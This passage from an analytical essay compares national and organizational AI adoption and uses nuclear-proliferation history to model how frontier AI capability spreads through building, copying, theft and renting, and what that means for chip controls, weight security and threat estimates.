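The difference probably comes from the methods. According to Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*, the company adjusts data from its own products for each country's devices, internet access and population. Any error in those adjustments changes the ranking. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) adds that the estimates leave out AI built into other software, such as office programs, which may matter most in countries where firms buy a lot of it. Bick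 and colleagues recruited their respondents online. This has its own risks, but earlier surveys of this type in the United States closely matched official statistics, so their results are probably the better guide to AI use at work.

Occasional and heavy users count equally in Microsoft's figures. Measured in time, AI use takes up 5.2% of all working hours in the United States, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy. Workers' estimates of the time they save with AI add up to 2.3% of all working hours in the United States and 1.0–1.8% in the European countries.

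Across eight European countries, the share of firms that use AI also has a correlation of 0.81 with average management scores. However, eight countries is a very small sample, and the scores date from 2013 and 2014. Richer European countries also use more AI, so the correlation could reflect wealth or education.

The share of European Union firms that use AI rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, and the spread between European countries doubled as the leaders pulled further ahead. If access were all that limited AI use, the other countries should be catching up by now, but the early leaders may have more of the industries where AI is useful.

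### Government agencies and armed forces

Evidence on public bodies is thinner, and much of it consists of their own staff's estimates. In late 2024, about 20,000 British civil servants tried Copilot for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade, which evaluated its own 1,000 licenses, found no solid evidence that the time saved made it more productive. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office found that the number of generative AI uses at selected federal agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, though this count shows little about whether any of them worked.

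Access spread quickly in the American armed forces too. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that first offered Google's Gemini, to about three million military and civilian staff. The Pentagon reported more than a million users within roughly two months.

Changing how a headquarters works took much longer. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which uses AI software called Maven to help find targets. According to Probasco's 2024 report, the corps used about 20 people to match the targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. Since 2020, the corps had held exercises in which soldiers tried out the software and engineers revised it. These exercises fit Horowitz's emphasis on experimentation, but the staffing comparison is one unit's own estimate, and better sensors and communications since 2003 must account for some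 of the gain.

### Whether builders are also the best users

Firms can use AI well without building it. Nearly all the firms in these surveys buy their AI, and they don't seem to need research departments. In Coyle and colleagues' sample, 41% of AI users did their own research and development or planned to, compared with 46% of non-users. The difference is small, but it is the opposite of what we would expect from Cohen and Levinthal's idea that research helps firms absorb outside technology. Firms that build AI don't always use it well either. Meta, for example, misjudged how soon agents could take over its own employees' work.

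Which countries use AI well depends on the measure. Singapore has no frontier developer but ranks second in the world by Microsoft's count. Yet Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026) reports that only 24% of AI users there think their leaders clearly agree on an AI strategy, slightly below the world average of 26%. Individuals in Singapore have evidently taken up AI faster than their employers. The United States has most of the frontier developers and is far down Microsoft's list, but it ranks first among the seven countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed, in both the share of workers who use AI and the hours they spend on it.

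Better management, rather than the presence of AI developers, could explain the American lead in using AI at work. American firms have scored higher on management than European firms since long before ChatGPT, when they also got more out of ordinary computers. Neither source allows a comparison between the United States and China, which is the one that matters most to Ding's argument. Microsoft has limited data on parts of China, and Bick and colleagues surveyed only Americans and Europeans.

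## What this means for forecasts of AI proliferation

Experts on nuclear weapons have repeatedly expected them to spread faster than they did. Hymans collects several of these forecasts, most of which rest on what states could buy or look up. Many forecasts of AI proliferation are similarly based on access to chips and money.

### The nuclear forecasting record

In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that within ten or fifteen years, governments would not find it difficult to make nuclear bombs "even in comparatively non-industrial countries". Hymans counts two more states that had done so by 1991, South Africa and Pakistan. Libya, Yugoslavia, Brazil and Iraq had tried without success. In 1982 Schelling added that an organization other than a government might acquire a few nuclear weapons in the 1980s or 1990s, but none is known to have done so.

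Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialized society with enough talent, money and determination could have a nuclear bomb "less than three years from 'go'". None of the 17 programs on Hymans's list was that fast, and only the United States came close, with three years. Brazil, one of Reed and Stillman's examples, had already given up on a program after 12 years. They thought countries without a full industrial base, such as Pakistan and North Korea, might need "a little longer", but by Hymans's dates those two took 18 and 29 years.

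The former CIA director George Tenet thought a hundred million dollars was enough to become a nuclear power. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* points out that Iraq spent about ten times that and failed.

Some of these forecasts are hard to score. Schelling wrote about difficulty and did not predict how many states would try. Nobody knows how fast Germany, another of Reed and Stillman's examples, could build a bomb today.

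Bad management also explains only the smaller part of the forecasting error. Hymans criticizes the common assumption that more than forty states could build a bomb within a few years. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but just 17 ever made a dedicated attempt, and most of those attempts succeeded. Anyone who expected forty nuclear powers was therefore wrong mostly about how many states would try, and less about how many would succeed.

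### Counting who can pay

The simplest forecast of AI proliferation uses only resources. It counts the actors whose budget is at least as large as the cost of training:

N(t) = number of actors with B ≥ C(t)

B is what an actor can spend, and C(t) is the cost at time t of training a model that meets a chosen standard. Whether the number of actors who can afford such a model rises or falls depends on that standard. Suppose the best current model costs $1 billion to train and 40 actors can afford it.

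The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls over time. If the compute needed drops sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and chip prices stay the same, matching today's best model will cost about $170 million after one year and $28 million after two. Far more than 40 actors could pay that.

The cost of reaching the moving frontier has been rising. The research brief *AI* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2026) describes calculations in which the leading developer's spending on compute grows 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the best model will cost $3.6 billion in a year and about $13 billion in two, and many of the 40 will drop out. Two forecasters using the same budgets can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether AI is spreading, because one is considering a fixed level of capability and the other is considering the frontier.

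The cost of one training run is also too low a threshold for judging who can afford to develop frontier AI, because a developer must pay for experiments, failed runs and staff as well. A forecaster who leaves out these expenses will count too many actors, even if all of them are well run.

### Adding the chance of failure

A better forecast multiplies the number of actors who can pay by the share who try and by the chance that a funded project succeeds:

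expected number of builders = N × q × p

where q is the share who try and p the chance of success. If all 40 try and each has a 0.9 chance of success, the expected number is 36. With a 0.25 chance, it is 10. Every change of 0.1 in p adds or removes four builders, so the forecast depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured.

The nuclear record can't supply a reliable success rate for AI projects. On Hymans's list, leaving out Iran, 7 of 7 nuclear programs succeeded before 1970 and 3 of 9 afterwards, or 10 of 16 overall. Applied to 40 AI projects, these rates give 40, 13 and 25 successes, so the choice of period alone can triple the forecast. The later rate is also based on only nine programs, and its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 70%, or between 3 and 28 successes.

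More data wouldn't solve the problem, because success means something different for AI than for nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even an old, crude bomb changes the state's position in the world. The value of AI rises gradually with performance. A forecaster therefore has to decide how close to the frontier counts as success, and a project that meets that standard can fall short of it six months later because the frontier has advanced.

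AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who builds it. Every program on Hymans's list belonged to a government, but *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. If the nuclear rates apply anywhere in AI, they apply to secret state laboratories, which are a small part of the industry.

The number of builders depends almost as much on how many try as on their chance of success. If only 15 of the 40 try, the expected number of builders falls from 36 to about 14 at the higher success rate, and from 10 to about 4 at the lower one. Many governments and companies that could afford a frontier project will probably prefer to rent a model, as Apple did.

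Averaging the two success rates would be a mistake. A forecaster who thinks 0.9 and 0.25 are equally likely gets an average of 23 builders, but the actual number will rarely be 23. If the projects are independent, there will usually be between 5 and 15 builders if the true rate is 0.25, and between 32 and 40 if it is 0.9. It is more honest to give both scenarios and say what would distinguish them.

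### Ways around weak organization

So far the calculation covers only actors who build a model themselves. Suppose a badly run organization has a 0.2 chance of building a model at some level and an independent 0.9 chance of copying one. It ends up with nothing only if both attempts fail, so its chance of having the capability is

1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.9) = 0.92

If better management raised a state or firm's chance of building a capability itself from 0.2 to 0.9, its chance of having that capability by any route would rise only from 0.92 to 0.99. Organizational capacity may therefore limit which states and firms develop a capability first without limiting which ones acquire it later.

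The chances of building a model and of copying one are probably not independent, since an organization that can't build a model may also be bad at copying one. But this hardly matters, because the combined chance can't be lower than the 0.9 chance of copying alone. A bigger problem is that all the copiers depend on the same few developers. Out of 40 such organizations, about 37 would have the capability, but only 8 would if there were nothing left to copy.

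| Route | What the actor gets | What it still needs | What could close the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading an open-weight model | A model some months behind the frontier | Chips to run it and people to adapt it | Developers stop releasing weights |
| Distillation | A better model of its own | Chips, training skill and access to a stronger model's answers | Providers restrict that access |
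| Theft of weights | An exact copy, perhaps of an unreleased model | Chips to run it | Better security |
| Hiring a whole team | The ability to build | Chips, time and an offer the team will accept | Rivals pay more, or the team refuses to move |
| Renting access | One of the best released models | Money and the provider's permission | The provider or its government cuts off access |

#### Open-weight models

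Downloading an open-weight model requires the least skill of any route that leaves the actor in control of the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

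Most of the major open models that Raschka examined were roughly two to six months behind the frontier when they came out. The lag shows no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, closer than Kimi K3 in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the average lag was four months, slightly more than in October 2025. Barry calculates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the lag is longer for cyber skills, at six to seven months.

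These figures could understate the lag, because labs may have had equally good private models before they released anything. The figures also describe the best open model, so an organization that can't run or adapt it will be further behind.

Klyman and Piliero point out that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer releases it, and that removing its safety guardrails is easy and cheap.

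#### Distillation and theft

Distillation probably helps moderately capable organizations more than weak ones, because the copier still has to train a model. It is also a poor way to take the lead, since the copier learns from a model that already exists. The owner of the stronger model can also make copying harder, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026.

A thief needs little of the developer's know-how to run a stolen model, but the model soon becomes outdated. If open models catch up in three to six months, a single theft gives the thief a lead of only about that long over those who wait for open models. The lead would last longer if the stolen model were unreleased, if the thief could steal again, or if the model helped with the thief's own research.

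#### Hiring and renting

According to *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, would-be nuclear states that advertised for foreign experts also heard from "con men, kooks, and spies", and often couldn't tell them from real experts. AI developers can judge recruits more easily, because anyone can test the models a team has already built. Still, a team that did well at one company may do less well at another. Microsoft, for example, had no leading model two years after it hired most of Inflection's staff.

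Renting access to a model takes even less organizational capacity than downloading one, and customers get a newer model. But the provider can monitor customers and cut them off, so forecasts should count renters separately from actors who hold a copy. The difference will matter to an army that expects to fight the provider's home country, though it may not matter to a hospital.

### When AI does the research and engineering

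All of these routes bring in something another organization has made, but AI that does research and engineering could help a weak organization build for itself. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

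AI can still do part of an organization's work more easily than it can replace the organization. To test whether AI could automate Epoch AI, the organization gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The answer was "not yet" (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But Claude's share of research grew so fast in six months that this answer may soon be out of date.

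#### AI as a replacement for scarce skills

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that AI may soon replace some of the skilled people and tacit knowledge that nuclear programs have needed. They are replying partly to Montgomery, who expects states to struggle with new technologies as they did with centrifuges. Allison and Herzog answer that centrifuges were specialized hardware, while businesses everywhere use general-purpose AI, so most states probably already have people skilled with it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of military drone operations.

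The same reasoning applies to building AI. If models become able to provide the know-how for running a large cluster, a new developer could rent in a week expertise that used to take years of practice to acquire. Management might be harder to replace, but an AI system that reads every team's logs could at least notice problems that involve several teams, as agents did in *No Second Run*.

Allison and Herzog also simulate a race between technologies that help states build and hide a nuclear program and technologies that help others detect one. They assume one secret attempt every 20 years on average. Their model gives 0.17 undetected attempts per decade if AI progress levels off and 0.40 with the fastest progress. Large, early investments in detection reduce the first rate to almost zero, but the second only to 0.39.

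Allison and Herzog chose the growth rates to illustrate possible futures, so the simulation isn't evidence that AI will replace tacit knowledge. It also leaves out organizational failure by counting every undetected attempt as a success. If only a third of undetected attempts succeeded, as with the later programs on Hymans's list, the simulation's figure of 0.40 would fall to 0.13. The dispute is over whether AI would raise that success rate.

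#### AI as a reward for good organization

Montgomery thinks new technologies rarely change the balance between states that want nuclear weapons and those trying to stop them. Users of AI still face the old problems with know-how and governance, and they may also find that the AI is fragile or that they can't tell how it reached a result.

For AI developers, this suggests that agents will help most where the organization already has clean records, reliable tests and people who can check the work. A lab that ignores bad news from its engineers could also ignore it from an agent. In the Kenyan experiment, too, the AI adviser helped only the businesses that were already doing well.

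Both sides could be right. Suppose a leading lab needs 12 months to make a certain amount of progress and a weak lab needs 24, and AI agents cut those times to 6 and 18 months. The weak lab now reaches any fixed level sooner, as Allison and Herzog would expect. But the leader now moves three times as fast as the weak lab, up from twice as fast, so the weak lab falls further behind the frontier.

Analysts can check which effect is larger by watching newcomers. If AI replaces scarce skills, developers with little experience should start to produce competitive models with their own training runs, and the time they need should fall faster than the leaders' time between models. If AI mainly helps well-organized developers, the same few labs should stay ahead even as newcomers gain access to the same agents. In 2026 the leading labs also had stronger models than outsiders could rent, which gives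 them an advantage in either case.

### Whether a lag of a few months matters

A follower that is always four months behind might have nearly everything it wants or might lose every contest with the leader. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the best. They measure performance by loss, a model's error in predicting text. The part of the loss that more compute can remove shrinks as effective compute C grows, so the gap between a small developer and a large one is

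gap = A × C_small^(−α) − A × C_large^(−α)

where A and α are positive constants and α is less than 1. To keep the arithmetic easy, let A be 1 and α be 0.5. If the small developer has 1 unit of compute and the large one 100, the gap is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Later, better chips and methods have raised the small developer to 100 units, while the large one, which also spends more each year, has a million. The gap is now 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.099. The large developer's advantage in compute has grown from 100-fold to 10,000-fold, yet the difference in loss has shrunk to about a ninth.

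However, a small difference in loss can still matter a great deal. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether followers catch up depends on how one measures performance. They eventually catch up on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored out of 100. On a measure without a limit, they catch up only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

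One example compares two software engineers. The first checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right. Since no agent can be right more than 100% of the time, cheaper models will eventually be good enough for this engineer. The second wants to hand over the longest possible task, and models with more compute behind them will stay better at that.

Even if open models stay the same number of months behind closed ones, the gap in the length of tasks they can complete can grow. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind on this measure, and that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). When the best closed model manages 12 hours, the best open one manages about 7. Eleven months later, with the same lag, they manage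 48 hours and about 28, so the gap has grown from about 5 hours to about 20.

Mozilla also finds that task length has been doubling faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. That seems doubtful, because Epoch AI's more general measure showed the lag growing slightly, and developers of open models depend partly on the leaders for ideas and training data.

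A forecast is most useful when it starts by specifying a task. A model from six months ago may be good enough to write routine software or answer medical questions, in which case nearly everyone with modest funds will have the capability. In a contest such as attacking and defending computer networks, the side with the better model may win, even if the other side's model would have been astonishing a year earlier.

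### Chip controls, model security and warning time

Chip controls mainly delay developers. AI Frontiers argues that they give a country a limited time, and that the main question is how to use it.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so controls that slow Chinese labs also slow everyone who waits for their releases. This effect is limited because developers elsewhere release models too. If Chinese labs stopped releasing weights, followers would have to rely on Ergo, which is about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

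Where organizational capacity is the binding limit, chip controls do little to change who reaches the frontier. But a ministry that couldn't train a frontier model with the chips could still use them to run a downloaded model, or rent them to a better-run foreign company. A government that allows a sale because the buyer is badly organized should therefore also consider who else might use the chips.

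Controls can also produce information. Large orders of advanced chips could reveal who is planning a frontier project, much as orders for parts exposed Khan's customers. Montgomery adds that a ban may signal that a technology is valuable, whereas continued sales make the buyer dependent and easier to monitor.

#### Security of weights

Protecting model weights does more to limit AI proliferation if weak organizations can copy models much more easily than they can build them. Suppose better security and fewer open releases cut an organization's chance of copying a model from 0.9 to 0.5. For an organization with a 0.2 chance of building one itself, the chance of having the capability falls from 0.92 to 0.60. For one with a 0.9 chance of building, it falls only from 0.99 to 0.95. Security therefore matters most against actors with little capacity, which may include terrorist groups and badly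 run dictatorships.

A lab's security can't keep a capability from spreading for long if another developer releases an equally good model a few months later. But few defenders are ready during those months, and a lab's unreleased models may be further ahead than public comparisons show. Restricting open releases would slow the spread for longer, but it would do serious harm to the companies, researchers and governments that rely on them. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

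#### Warning time

A nuclear program usually gives years of warning because a state has to build large plants and move equipment and people. A new frontier lab also gives some warning because it needs a large data center and a lot of electricity, but a group that downloads a model gives no warning.

Defenders can get early warning of what followers will be able to do by watching the leaders' models. Once a closed model can do something dangerous, defenders have roughly a few months to prepare before open-weight models catch up. They have longer if the lab finds the capability in its own tests and tells them before release. Defenders who wait for evidence that a particular hostile group has the capability will probably be too late.

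Allison and Herzog's simulation supports acting early, although it concerns nuclear programs. In the simulation, when technology improves quickly, introducing a better detector two years sooner reduces the risk more than making the detector twice as good.

### The cost of error in each direction

Overestimating the spread of nuclear weapons has had terrible consequences. After 1991, American officials worried that Iraq might again be hiding a large nuclear program, which Hymans considers a key reason for the 2003 invasion. He also warns that bombing a slow program can speed it up by uniting its scientists behind the government. A government that thinks a rival is about to build frontier AI, when the rival's lab is actually failing, could make a similar mistake by sabotaging the lab or rushing its own project.

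Overestimates can also do damage in peacetime. Officials who believe dozens of countries will soon have frontier labs may restrict harmless research and trade. Openness can even slow a dangerous program, as it did in Yugoslavia.

Underestimates are dangerous too. Inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear program, and China tested its bomb three years ahead of its own target. With AI, forecasters are most likely to underestimate a country by assuming that weak labs will keep it from having powerful AI, when its army or criminals may already be running someone else's model.

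A government should be more certain of a threat before taking an action that is more expensive or harmful. Suppose strengthening hospital computer systems costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss if attackers obtained a certain AI capability. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of them obtaining it is above 5%. The threat should be far more likely to justify a military strike, because a strike kills people, can't be undone, and may start a war over a project that would have failed anyway. Even if the low estimates of organizational capacity are right, there would be enough copying of AI capabilities to justify the hospital defenses. But those estimates are also a strong reason to doubt any claim that a rival must be stopped by force before it takes the lead.
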